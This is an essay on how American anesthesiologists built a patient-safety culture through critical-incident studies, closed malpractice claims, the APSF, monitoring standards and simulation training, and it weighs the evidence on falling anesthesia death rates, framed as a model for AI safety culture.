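# Anesthesiology's patient-safety reforms as a model for AI safety culture

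## What made anesthesiologists start studying their own mistakes?

Anesthesiologists keep patients unconscious, free of pain and alive during surgery. In the late 1970s, a research group in Boston began collecting and analyzing anesthesiologists' mistakes, and over the next decade American anesthesiologists used that kind of evidence to build several safety institutions. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, called anesthesiology the acknowledged leader among medical specialties in addressing patient safety. People concerned with AI cite the case because it suggests that a field can deliberately build a safety culture and use data to guide it. Some AI researchers now want similar systems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organizations that deploy AI to report and study near misses, events that could have caused harm but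 did not.

A safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that shape how an organization treats risk, error and bad news. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that culture affects safety indirectly, by determining which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. It cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's point that engineers tend to mistake culture for something they can install, like an operating system. In anesthesiology, the action that had to become legitimate was describing one's own mistakes to someone who would record and count them.

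### How an anesthetic goes wrong

NYSORA's *scope of anesthesia practice* compares the three main phases of an anesthetic to a flight, with induction as the takeoff, maintenance as the time in the air, and emergence as the landing. At induction, the anesthetist (a physician or a specially trained nurse) gives drugs that make the patient unconscious. Often another drug paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. The anesthetist then passes a tube through the mouth into the windpipe (intubation) and connects it through a set of hoses, called the breathing circuit, to a machine that supplies oxygen mixed with anesthetic gases. From then on, the patient can't breathe unaided or tell anyone that something is wrong, and if oxygen stops arriving, the brain suffers permanent damage within minutes.

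Ordinary slips can stop an anesthetized patient from getting enough oxygen. A hose can work loose from the breathing tube. Someone can turn down the oxygen by reaching for the wrong knob, or pick up the wrong one of two similar syringes. The tube can also enter the esophagus, which lies just behind the windpipe, so that the machine inflates the stomach. This last error is easy to miss because the patient may look well at first. Pierce (1986), in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, noted that even a pulse oximeter, a clip that continuously measures blood oxygen, can take several minutes to show the problem if the lungs held plenty of oxygen beforehand.

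The profession learned little from deaths caused by such events. Ellison Pierce, who chaired the anesthesia department at New England Deaconess Hospital in Boston, cited an estimated rate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4,000 anesthetics. A hospital that gave 10,000 anesthetics a year would therefore expect one to three such deaths, and an anesthetist could work for years without seeing one. Pierce thought hospital staff and administrators lost interest because the deaths were so rare. Unlike Britain and Australia, the United States also had no satisfactory national reporting system, so nobody could easily compare the scattered cases.

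Even the cases a hospital reviewed were hard to interpret. Pierce repeated the anesthesiologist Arthur Keats's warning that an unknown number of bad outcomes come from the patient's disease or an unusual reaction, and that anesthetists should not be blamed for those. When reviewers did find a fault, it was mostly a lapse of vigilance, according to *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety* (Maxwell, DeAnda and Gaba, 1987). A department can do little about that finding except tell people to pay attention.

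### Cooper's 1978 study

Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer, joined the anesthesia bioengineering team at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1972 and found the equipment of the time primitive and, combined with human error, sometimes lethal. In 1973 Cooper gave a paper on anesthesia machine design at a NATO-sponsored conference, where someone suggested using the critical-incident technique to study errors in the operating room. That suggestion set the direction of Cooper's work. Almost nobody funded research on medical error, so money was short, and a few local physicians disliked having an engineer tell them what to do. Cooper told Mass General in 2022 that the support of the department's chair, Richard Kitz, made all the difference.

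The technique grew out of the US Army Air Forces' wartime Aviation Psychology Program, which developed ways to select and classify aircrews. The psychologist John Flanagan described it in 1954. An investigator asks people who do a job to describe specific occasions when something significant happened, good or bad, and then sorts the descriptions to find patterns. *Critical incidents in a tertiary care clinic for internal medicine* credits an author named Blum with bringing the technique to anesthesia in 1971, before Cooper used it.

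Cooper's group narrowed Flanagan's idea to undesirable events that were preventable. They used "critical incident" to mean a human error or equipment failure that led, or could have led, to harm. An incident qualified only if the anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or a piece of equipment had stopped working normally. The investigators left out any incident they doubted was preventable.

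Harmful accidents were rare, so anesthesiologists solved the problem of having few cases to study by counting events that had harmed nobody. Wald and Shojania, in *Incident Reporting*, a review for a US government health agency, cite estimates that these harmless events occur 3 to 300 times as often as harmful ones. People are also more willing to describe them, because they carry less guilt and little legal risk. Wald and Shojania use "near miss" only for an error that somebody caught and "no harm event" for cases where the patient was merely lucky, but in looser usage "near miss" covers both. The method assumes that near misses and accidents share the same patterns of causes, as Barach and Small (2000) state outright in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*.

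Cooper, Newbower, Long and colleagues (1978), in *Preventable anesthesia mishaps*, reported the results. The team conducted 47 interviews with staff and resident anesthesiologists at one urban teaching hospital and extracted 359 preventable incidents, or between seven and eight per interview. They coded each description under 23 categories of detail and used a computer to look for trends. The incidents ran from a faulty laryngoscope to a disconnected breathing circuit that killed the patient. The ten commonest types, in order, were these:

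| Rank | Incident | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Breathing-circuit disconnection | A hose comes off and the lungs receive no gas |
| 2 | Inadvertent gas-flow change | Somebody alters the oxygen or anesthetic flow without meaning to |
| 3 | Syringe swap | The patient receives the wrong drug |
| 4 | Gas supply problem | Oxygen or another gas fails to reach the machine properly |
| 5 | Intravenous disconnection | Fluids and drugs leak away before they reach the vein |
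| 6 | Laryngoscope malfunction | The lighted blade for viewing the windpipe fails |
| 7 | Premature extubation | The breathing tube comes out too early |
| 8 | Breathing-circuit connection error | Somebody joins the hoses wrongly |
| 9 | Hypovolemia | The patient has too little circulating blood or fluid |
| 10 | Airway device moves | The tube shifts from its proper position |

Human error was involved in 82 percent of the incidents and outright equipment failure in 14 percent; 16 incidents fit neither category. The factors that often accompanied the incidents were more useful than these percentages. *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* lists inadequate experience, unfamiliarity with the equipment or the operation, poor communication, haste and distraction among them. Poor equipment design also contributed to many categories of human error.

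In an early follow-up at a second hospital, most results were similar, but the pattern for relief, when one anesthetist takes over a case from another, was strikingly different. Handovers there caused as many incidents as they uncovered. The investigators suspected that the two hospitals transferred responsibility differently, and concluded that relief helps only when the outgoing anesthetist carefully passes on information and authority. By 1986 Pierce was recommending that departments write guidelines for handovers.

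### The 1984 study and the limits of the method

Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984) extended the work to four hospitals in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management*, a larger study that collected 1,089 incidents from 139 anesthesiologists, residents and nurse-anesthetists. Seventy of these incidents, about one in sixteen, had contributed to a substantive bad outcome for the patient. Human error again dominated. They proposed ten strategies for preventing incidents or detecting them in time, and suggested classifying incidents by the strategy that would have worked instead of by the severity of the outcome. That scheme would group a fatal disconnection with one that somebody notices after ten seconds, because the same alarm would catch both.

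This way of thinking shifts attention from the first slip to what follows it. Maxwell and colleagues described how a simple incident can grow into a critical one and then, if nobody detects and corrects it, into an accident. Small failures are routine during anesthesia, so safety often depends on recovering from them. They also pointed out that at least a third of the critical incidents in the Cooper group's data involved mental errors by people who were adequately vigilant. This is probably the best argument in the material against the old view that inattention was the problem, since being more watchful doesn't help someone who sees a warning but misreads it.

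Interviews cannot show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many the participants forgot or kept to themselves, and nobody counted the anesthetics in which one might have occurred. Cooper's group acknowledged this in 1978 and discussed only relative frequencies. Even those deserve some caution, because people remember frightening and odd events better than routine ones, and clinicians who agree to talk about their errors may differ from those who don't. Looking back on the studies in *Critical Incidents, Anesthesia Safety And Record Keeping*, Cooper (2000) said that they gave a broad picture of error but that memory is "incomplete and often inaccurate".

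Later research shows how incomplete any one source can be. Wald and Shojania describe a hospital study that compared physician interviews, backed by email reminders, with the ordinary incident-reporting system. Of 168 adverse events, only one appeared in both. Interviews evidently uncover some, but not all, of the events that official reports miss.

The 1978 study also had no comparison group of uneventful cases. If anesthetists are hurried in half of all operations, finding haste in half of the incidents would not show that haste makes incidents more likely. The associated factors were good leads for further study, consistent with the paper's stated aim of finding patterns that needed careful prospective investigation.

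### Is "human error" an explanation?

Some safety researchers came to distrust the 82 percent figure. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, cite it alongside similar numbers from aviation and other industries. They argue that such counts create the impression of a "human error problem", and that managers respond by imposing stricter rules on people or replacing them with automation. Observers apply the label "human error" when they already know how the case ended. Cook and Woods see an error as a symptom that should prompt an investigation into training, equipment, staffing and conflicting goals, but too often the investigation stops once an error is found. Paté-Cornell and colleagues, in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, also trace many anesthetic errors to organization and management.

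The criticism partly applies to the 1978 numbers. An incident counted only if a person had departed from accepted practice or a device had stopped working normally, so the 82 percent describes a preselected set of cases and doesn't measure what share of all anesthetic harm comes from error. The rule also biases the results toward human error. If an anesthetist confuses two similar knobs that both work as built and turns the wrong one, the incident is recorded as human error because the machine has not malfunctioned.

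The criticism is weaker when applied to what Cooper's group did. They recorded 23 kinds of detail about each incident because they wanted to find conditions that someone could change, and they said that equipment design lay behind many of the human errors. The 1984 proposal to sort incidents by preventive strategy goes further in the same direction. An Australian program that gathered anonymous reports from 90 hospitals and practices later showed that the same incident can involve both human error and system failure. Wald and Shojania note that 79 percent of its first 2,000 reports involved human failures and 90 percent involved system failures, so most incidents must have involved both.

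### From research to action

The first organized international response came six years after the first study, which suggests that the findings alone did not move the profession to act. Insurance costs were one thing that did. In the 1970s and 1980s, malpractice premiums soared for American anesthesiologists, and Gaba recalls a danger that they might not be able to buy coverage at all. The problem was the size of the awards. By Pierce's figures, anesthesia accounted for about 3 or 4 percent of medical liability claims but more than 10 percent of the money paid out, because a patient who survives oxygen deprivation may need care for life. Eichhorn (2024), in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology*, reports a similar imbalance at the company that insured Harvard's physicians, where anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of the faculty but 12 percent of the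 payout. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a dual crisis of safety for patients and insurance for their doctors.

According to Eichhorn (2010), in *The APSF at 25*, Pierce saw that making anesthesia safer was the solution to both accidents and malpractice costs. The insurance crisis could instead have led anesthesiologists to keep quiet about their mishaps for fear of lawsuits. Pierce suspected that the profession's close attention to those mishaps was already encouraging people to sue.

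Pierce had been collecting accident reports since 1962, when his department assigned him, then a junior faculty member, a lecture on anesthesia accidents. The subject became personal when a friend's daughter died after an unrecognized esophageal intubation during dental surgery. On April 22, 1982, the ABC television program *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage", which told viewers to avoid general anesthesia if they could. One speaker described a New York hospital where two anesthesia staff covered five operating rooms and, when asked how they managed, said that they "run quickly and pray a lot". The program also covered a patient left in a coma after an anesthesiologist turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide.

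Pierce was then first vice president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) and would become its president in October 1983. In *Looking Back*, Pierce (2007) calls the program a watershed. The society already reviewed the quality of its members' work, but it had never treated patient safety as a separate subject. Pierce persuaded its leaders to create a Committee on Patient Safety and Risk Management. It is hard to say how much would have happened under a different president, and most accounts of these years, including those by Pierce, Eichhorn and Gaba, come from people who later held posts in the movement's main foundation. Still, these accounts agree that the timing was lucky. The public scandal came just as Pierce, who had kept files on anesthesia accidents for twenty years, was about to become president, and after Cooper's group had shown that such accidents could be studied.

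The last step began in England, where Kitz lectured on Cooper's findings. T. Cecil Gray, a senior British anesthetist in the audience, suggested an international meeting on preventable injuries. Kitz, Cooper and Pierce organized it in Boston in 1984, right after the ASA's annual meeting, and about 50 anesthesiologists came from the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Belgium. They argued loudly, above all about monitoring equipment, and by Pierce's account agreed most on how to define outcomes, morbidity and mortality. A small group stayed after the closing session, and Pierce presented them with a plan for an independent body devoted only to anesthesia safety. This body became the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

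## What did the profession build, and how did each part work?

Most of the incidents Cooper's group collected had harmed nobody. The ASA turned to anesthesiologists' malpractice insurers to study serious injuries nationwide.

### The Closed Claims Project

A malpractice claim closes when the patient drops it, the two sides settle or a court decides it. By then the insurer's file typically holds the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the amount paid. Cheney (1999) explained in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* that these files were attractive because insurers had already gathered detailed accounts of severe injuries in a few offices. Such injuries were too rare to study easily through hospital records, even across several hospitals.

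The Closed Claims Project began in 1984 under the ASA's Committee on Professional Liability, which Cheney chaired, and the ASA paid for all of it. Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to visit insurers, read the files and fill in a standardized form. They accepted a claim only if they could reconstruct the injury and the events leading up to it (Posner, 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*), and they excluded claims for damaged teeth. A project investigator then checked the volunteer's view of what had caused the injury and whether the care was appropriate. If the investigator had doubts, a second one read the claim, and if there was still disagreement, three investigators discussed the claim and decided. The database doesn't identify patients, doctors, hospitals or insurers, and nobody can trace an entry back to its file. By 1999 it held more than 4,000 claims from 35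 insurers.

Among the first 900 claims, the investigators found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. The staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. A spinal anesthetic blocks the nerves that keep blood vessels tight, so the investigators suspected that chest compressions were not pushing enough blood to the brain. They recommended giving epinephrine as soon as the heart rate and blood pressure fall sharply.

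Failures of breathing were the largest group. In *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), the investigators counted 522 among 1,541 claims, or 34 percent, and 85 percent of these patients had died or suffered brain damage. Three mechanisms accounted for about three-quarters of the group:

| Mechanism | Claims | Share of respiratory claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate ventilation (too little gas exchange, exact cause unknown) | 196 | 38% |
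| Breathing tube in the esophagus | 94 | 18% |
| Difficulty placing the tube in the windpipe | 87 | 17% |

Reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the respiratory injuries, but only 36 percent of those that followed a difficult intubation, where the anesthetist usually knows there is a problem and can't fix it. The cases where the tube had gone into the esophagus were strong evidence that anesthetists could not rely on their usual check of its position. They normally listened to the chest with a stethoscope, but in 48 percent of the esophageal cases where the record showed that someone had done so, the listener wrongly concluded that the tube was in the windpipe.

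The claims, like Cooper's interviews, couldn't be used to calculate rates. The participating companies insured about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists, but nobody knew how many anesthetics those doctors had given. Some injured patients never file a claim, and some people file without an apparent injury. Comparing shares over time can also mislead, because a rise in claims for minor injuries lowers the share for deaths even if just as many patients die. Cheney concluded that closed claims could suggest hypotheses about injuries but couldn't be used to test them.

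The project's investigators helped set up a pediatric cardiac arrest registry that did count anesthetics. Its 63 hospitals reported nearly 300 arrests in more than a million anesthetics, a rate of 2.7 per 10,000.

### Judging care when the outcome is known

Another weakness was that the reviewers could all share the same bias, and every one of them knew how the patient had fared. The investigators had given 48 claim summaries to 42 anesthesiologists to test whether they agreed with one another. According to APSF's *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications* (1990), people from widely different backgrounds produced a cohesive set of judgments, but a shared bias could also produce that agreement.

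Caplan, Posner and Cheney measured that bias in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). They took 21 cases with bad outcomes and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

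This result weakens some of the project's findings. For example, reviewers rated the care substandard in 90 percent of the inadequate-ventilation claims, and most patients with respiratory injuries had died or suffered brain damage. The true share of substandard care is probably lower, though nobody can say by how much. The stethoscope finding is less affected because it depends mainly on what the anesthetist did and concluded at the time.

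### The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation

Pierce and his colleagues incorporated the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) on September 30, 1985. They wanted a body free of the bureaucracy of government and large organizations. Stoelting adds in *APSF History* that independence let the foundation discuss accidents openly. But the foundation still had ties to the profession and the government. Pierce, its first president, had just led the ASA, which also gave it money, and an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sat on its board.

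APSF's board brought together people who might otherwise have blamed one another. Its founding statement, *Safety Foundation Organized* (Cooper and Pierce, 1986), listed 30 directors from anesthesiology, nurse anesthesia, drug and device companies, insurers, hospitals, engineering and the FDA. Cooper and Pierce reasoned that a death under anesthesia is also a problem for the company that made the machine, the hospital that owned it and the insurer that must pay. According to APSF's twentieth-anniversary history, the founders set aside political differences between physicians and nurse anesthetists by appointing three nurse anesthetists.

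The foundation planned two activities for its first year, a newsletter and a research fund. It sent the newsletter to about 45,000 people, far more than the number of American anesthesiologists. The newsletter printed new standards, discussed equipment and sometimes broke news. *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years* (Eichhorn, 2025) describes the newsletter's reports of carbon monoxide poisoning in patients who were almost always the first of the day. The chemical that removes carbon dioxide from the breathing circuit had dried out completely, and it produced carbon monoxide on contact with certain anesthetic gases. The reports led to a long discussion and eventually a conference on how to prevent the poisoning.

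The research fund was open to applicants from outside the specialty, including sociologists and organizational scientists. By 2020 it had awarded more than $13.5 million to 145 principal investigators, according to Warner and Stoelting's *Our Founders and Their Gift of Core Principles* (2020).

Some of this money comes from companies with products to sell. APSF's *Corporate and Community Donors* for 2025 lists $340,000 from the ASA and 13 companies at giving levels from $15,000 to $60,000. At those levels, the companies gave about $565,000 in total. Medtronic, which makes patient monitors, also funded a separate $150,000 research grant. According to APSF's *Corporate Giving*, supporters can attend meetings with the foundation's leaders, and up to six can sponsor its main conference, which issues safety recommendations.

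A monitor manufacturer gains when a respected body recommends more monitoring, even if the advice is right. Warner, the foundation's president in 2020, and Stoelting, his predecessor, wrote that the shared value of patient safety "negated" any concerns about conflicts of interest. That is too strong, because a company can sincerely want safe patients and still overrate its own product. Plaat and Silvey, in *Conflicts of Interest*, take the more cautious view that people in health care must identify such conflicts and define strategies for managing them. Stoelting also argues that insisting on firm evidence can delay useful safety technology. He may be right, but the argument is uncomfortable because the foundation takes money from the makers of that technology.

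The foundation does have some protections. Its board includes competing companies as well as doctors, nurses and insurers, and its newsletter prints authors' declarations of interest. It also has no power to require anyone to buy or use anything. APSF (2025) says that it "neither writes nor promulgates standards" and leaves that to the professional societies.

### The monitoring standards

The first mandatory standards came from Harvard. Its nine teaching hospitals shared a captive insurer, a company set up to cover their own doctors and hospitals. The insurer told the nine chiefs of anesthesia that their departments' claims were excessive, and a committee under John Eichhorn studied every anesthesia claim from 1976 through 1984. In a 2023 lecture, Eichhorn recalled that most of the catastrophic accidents involved an unrecognized breathing problem. The shared insurer mattered because it held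 all the files and had a direct interest in preventing future claims.

Harvard adopted its minimum standards in 1985. They required the anesthetist to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and to continuously display the heart's electrical activity and monitor breathing and circulation. Arizona's anesthesiologists had endorsed monitoring guidelines a few weeks earlier, but Harvard made its rules compulsory. The committee expected resistance and saw none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), although Eichhorn later said adoption took "some convincing".

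Eichhorn took the Harvard text to a new ASA standards committee, which used it as a template. The ASA's House of Delegates approved a national version on October 21, 1986. These were its main provisions, as printed in ASA's *American Society of Anesthesiologists Standards for Basic Intra-Operative Monitoring* (1987):

| Subject | Required in 1986 | Only encouraged in 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | A qualified person in the room throughout | |
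| Oxygen | An oxygen analyzer with an alarm on the anesthesia machine; enough light to see the patient's color | Pulse oximetry |
| Breathing | Continual checks, such as watching the chest; confirmation that the tube is in the windpipe; a disconnection alarm when a ventilator is in use | Capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath |
| Circulation | Continuous electrocardiogram; blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes; under general anesthesia, one further method, such as feeling the pulse | |
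| Temperature | A thermometer within reach, and measurement when a change is likely | |

Into the 1980s, some anesthetists still left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment, Eichhorn (2020) recalled in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. Others looked around every five minutes, wrote down the vital signs and went back to a crossword. The standards, including the rule about staying in the room, were meant to replace these habits with constant attention, and the devices were meant to support that attention.

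The committee did not at first require the two most promising devices, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) reported that members worried about their cost, consistency and availability. The ASA made continuous pulse oximetry mandatory in 1989, once the instruments were common. Capnography, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide, took longer. The standards still only suggested it in February 1988 (Los Angeles Times, 1988), but by 1999 the ASA required it to confirm the position of a breathing tube (Cheney, 1999). Measuring carbon dioxide is a much better check than listening to the chest, because the lungs give it off with every breath and the stomach does not.

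The ASA later required carbon dioxide monitoring during moderate and deep sedation too, wherever the sedation takes place, as Becker's ASC's *ASA's Standards Revision Focusing on Ventilation Methods Set to Take Effect* reported. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* summarized the rules in September 2025, a month before the society's latest amendment. Their outline was almost unchanged from 1986. They required a qualified professional to remain present, with any exception safely delegated and documented, and to monitor oxygenation, breathing, circulation and temperature continuously, with suitable alarms.

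Much of the standards' force came from the courts. Both committees deliberately chose the word "standards" over "guidelines", and Eichhorn maintains that an anesthetist who willfully ignored them and injured a patient would certainly lose a malpractice suit. The 1986 text still allowed the responsible anesthesiologist to waive certain requirements in special circumstances, and the ASA recommended writing the reasons in the patient's record.

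The committees had evidence from case files but none from trials. In *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*, Gravenstein (1986) told the newsletter's readers that they would "search in vain for scientific evidence" that any particular set of rules helped the average patient. He expected such rules to spread anyway, since few anesthetists would want to explain why they had ignored the advice of recognized experts. Eichhorn doubts that the ASA would write such detailed standards today, partly because of their legal weight. The ASA's newer practice guidance is based on exhaustive literature searches and statistical review.

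### Simulation and crisis training

Monitors can warn anesthetists, who must still work out what the warning means and act on it. Emergencies are too rare to provide much practice, and nobody would want trainees to learn from them on real patients. David Gaba, an anesthesiologist at Stanford, helped to develop one of the first realistic mannequin simulators. In 1986 the foundation gave him its first research grant, to study how anesthetists solve problems during simulations in an operating room. In 1988 it supported him again to develop a model course in handling critical incidents.

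The course borrowed from airline training, in which crews rehearse emergencies in flight simulators and practice leading, communicating and dividing up tasks. In a typical session, a trainee anesthetizes a mannequin that has a pulse, breathes and is connected to working monitors. Colleagues or actors play the surgeon and nurses. An instructor in another room then starts a crisis, such as a failing oxygen supply, and changes the mannequin's condition in response to the trainee's actions. The trainee has to find the cause, treat the patient and direct the team while the alarms sound.

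A debriefing follows, often with a video recording. The group reviews what the trainee noticed and believed was happening at each point, and whether anyone in the room had useful information but didn't share it. This reveals the reasoning behind a mistake, whereas a hospital chart records that the wrong drug was given but rarely why. Participants can also discuss their mistakes more freely because no patient was harmed.

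It is much harder to show that the training protects patients. Someone who handles a second simulated crisis better than the first may just have become used to the simulator. Comparing injuries among the patients of trained and untrained anesthetists would be more convincing, but Cheney noted that prospective studies of such rare harm need large numbers of patients from many hospitals. Stoelting says simulators have "strong patient safety implications" and supports this with a list of their uses in education, team training and research, but gives no figures on patient outcomes. The case for simulation therefore relies more on reasoning and the example of aviation than the case for monitoring does.

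Gaba himself later stressed the limits of training. In a 2014 lecture titled "Competence and Teamwork Are Not Enough," he argued for cognitive aids, such as emergency checklists that a team can read from during a crisis. The foundation held a conference the next year on how to introduce them.

### How the parts fed one another

These efforts were closely connected in the case of monitoring. Before the ASA's committee wrote its standards, it read case files from Harvard's insurer, the State of Washington and the Closed Claims Project, and concluded that better monitoring would do the most good. The foundation's newsletter then published the standards in full. It also quoted Pierce's prediction that by the end of 1988 there would be enough pulse oximeters for every operating room in the country. Insurers had supplied the files, and their falling premiums gave anesthesiologists a financial reason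 to comply with the standards.

The claims data's contribution to the standards is uncertain. Cheney called the data the only substantial national evidence available to the committee, but he accepted that the standards might have been written without them. Personal ties may have mattered as much. Pierce started the claims project and the standards committee while president of the ASA, then led the foundation. Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee, served as secretary of the ASA's committee and edited the newsletter. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* credits this overlap for the work's strong coordination. It also meant that the same people often proposed the reforms and publicized them.

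Sometimes the information flowed back to the claims project. Claims involving difficult intubations led an ASA committee to call for guidelines, which the society published in 1993. The project's reviewers then began recording whether anesthetists in new cases had followed the guidelines and, if so, how the patient was still harmed. But a claim takes about five years to reach the database, so in 1999 Cheney did not yet have enough cases to judge whether the guidelines had helped.

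## How far did deaths fall, and did the reforms cause it?

Anesthesiology owes much of its reputation for safety to *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on medical error by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government. The Institute wrote that anesthesia killed 2 patients per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s, and that the rate had since fallen to about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000. That would be a 40- to 60-fold drop in under twenty years. *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage* lists the reasons the Institute gave: new technology, guidelines and standards, human-factors methods such as simulation, the APSF, and a leader who championed safety.

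### Lagasse's challenge

Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, pointed out that the Institute's source did not identify the studies behind these figures. He searched the literature from 1966 to 2000 and found 23 published rates. The rates for anesthesia-related deaths ranged from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708, and he saw no convincing decline in recent decades.

Only one study reported a rate as low as the Institute's. *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989) found a rate of 1 in 200,200 at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. It counted only deaths that happened during the operation, were caused solely by anesthesia, and involved patients who had been healthy or only mildly ill. If the Institute took its late-1990s figure from this series, as Lagasse suspected, then the "after" rate came mostly from years before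 the monitoring standards existed.

Lagasse also presented new data from two university hospital networks, covering 184,472 anesthetics between 1992 and 1999. Within two days of a procedure, 347 patients died. Committees of anesthesiologists judged that an error by an anesthesia practitioner had contributed to 14 of these deaths, or about 1 per 13,000 anesthetics. Stricter definitions give much lower rates. The committees thought the practitioner's contribution was major in only four cases (1 in 46,000), and only one of those four patients had been healthy or mildly ill before surgery (1 in 127,000 such patients).

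His figures also have weaknesses. With fourteen deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 24,000. The reviewers knew that each patient had died, which tends to make reviewers judge care more harshly. The literature search started in 1966 and so missed the earliest studies, which had much higher death rates. He also could not adjust for the patients' health. Anesthetists were treating older and sicker people over time, so anesthesia could have become safer even if the death rate stayed flat. Still, *Anesthetic-related cardiac arrest and its mortality* (2002), a study of another US teaching hospital from 1989 to 1999, found a similar rate of about 1 in 18,000 for deaths from cardiac arrests attributable to anesthesia.

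Cooper and Gaba replied in an editorial, "No myth: anesthesia is a model for addressing patient safety" (2002). The title defends how anesthesiologists addressed safety, not a particular death rate. Cooper and Gaba accepted that anesthesia still needed to become safer for less healthy patients. Gaba had already written two years earlier that the size and causes of the improvement were open to debate, so he was not backing away from the Institute's number.

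This reply answers part of the challenge. Lagasse credited the specialty with many safety advances, and nobody disputed that anesthesiologists had studied their errors and built institutions to prevent them. But other fields would copy those institutions to prevent harm, so it matters a great deal whether deaths fell by a factor of two or fifty.

### The main estimates

Beecher and Todd (1954) produced the oldest large American estimate, from ten university hospitals. *Epidemiology of anesthesia-related mortality in the United States, 1999-2005* (Li and colleagues, 2009) used death certificates to produce a national figure. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies with more than 21 million anesthetics. The most recent national estimate is in *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), from the Australian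 and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA). Its Australian figures cover every state and territory except Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory.

| Estimate | Period and population | Deaths counted | Denominator | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beecher and Todd | 1948–1952, ten US university hospitals | Anesthesia the main cause or an important contributor | 599,548 anesthetics | 1 in 1,560 |
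| Lagasse | 1992–1999, two US hospital networks | Anesthetic error contributed; death within two days | 184,472 anesthetics | 1 in 13,000 |
| Bainbridge and colleagues | 1990s–2000s, developed countries | Anesthesia contributed | 5.6 million anesthetics | 1 in 12,000 |
| Bainbridge and colleagues | 1990s–2000s, developed countries | Anesthesia the only cause | 8.6 million anesthetics | 1 in 40,000 |
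| Li and colleagues | 1999–2005, United States | Any anesthesia code on the death certificate | Hospital surgical discharges | 1 in 122,000 |
| ANZCA | 2018–2020, most of Australia | Anesthesia wholly or partly the cause | 10.5 million anesthetics | 1 in 64,000 |
| ANZCA | 2018–2020, most of Australia | Anesthesia the only cause | 10.5 million anesthetics | 1 in 350,000 |

Much of the spread comes from whether studies count only deaths caused solely by anesthesia or also those to which it contributed. In *Perianesthetic and Anesthesia-Related Mortality in a Southeastern United States Population* (2018), three anesthesiologists reviewed every detected death within 48 hours of an anesthetic at a large group practice. They found 592 among 785,467 anesthetics, or 1 in 1,300. They attributed four to anesthesia alone (1 in 196,000) and could not rule out a contribution in another 18 (1 in 44,000).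 The 95 percent confidence interval for the sole-cause rate is wide, from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 76,000, because it rests on only four deaths.

Death rates also depend on how sick the patients are. Anesthesiologists grade patients before surgery from 1 (healthy) to 5 (not expected to survive without the operation). In the Australian data, patients in the two healthiest grades had most of the procedures but only 7 of the 164 anesthesia-related deaths. *Is Anesthesia Dangerous?* (Gottschalk, Van Aken and colleagues, 2011) reported a fall from 64 deaths per 100,000 in the 1940s to 0.4 per 100,000. That is a 160-fold drop, but the later figure covers only patients without major disease, while the earlier one, from Beecher and Todd, includes sick patients.

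The time window also affects the count. A study that follows patients only until they leave the operating room will miss someone who inhales stomach contents during surgery and dies of the lung damage the next day. This omission matters. *Major study clarifies risks, severity of perioperative pulmonary aspiration* (Moura, 2025) reported preliminary results from 941,595 cases at seven Mass General Brigham hospitals between 2016 and 2023, where deaths from aspiration alone came to about 1 in 67,000.

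Measured death rates also depend on how completely deaths are reported. New South Wales reported 139 anesthesia-related deaths for 2018–2020, or 1 in 31,000 anesthetics. Queensland reported 11, or 1 in 280,000. Anesthesia is unlikely to be nine times safer in Queensland. The Australian committees use the same categories, but reporting is mandatory in some places and voluntary in others, and ANZCA acknowledges that some regions may miss cases.

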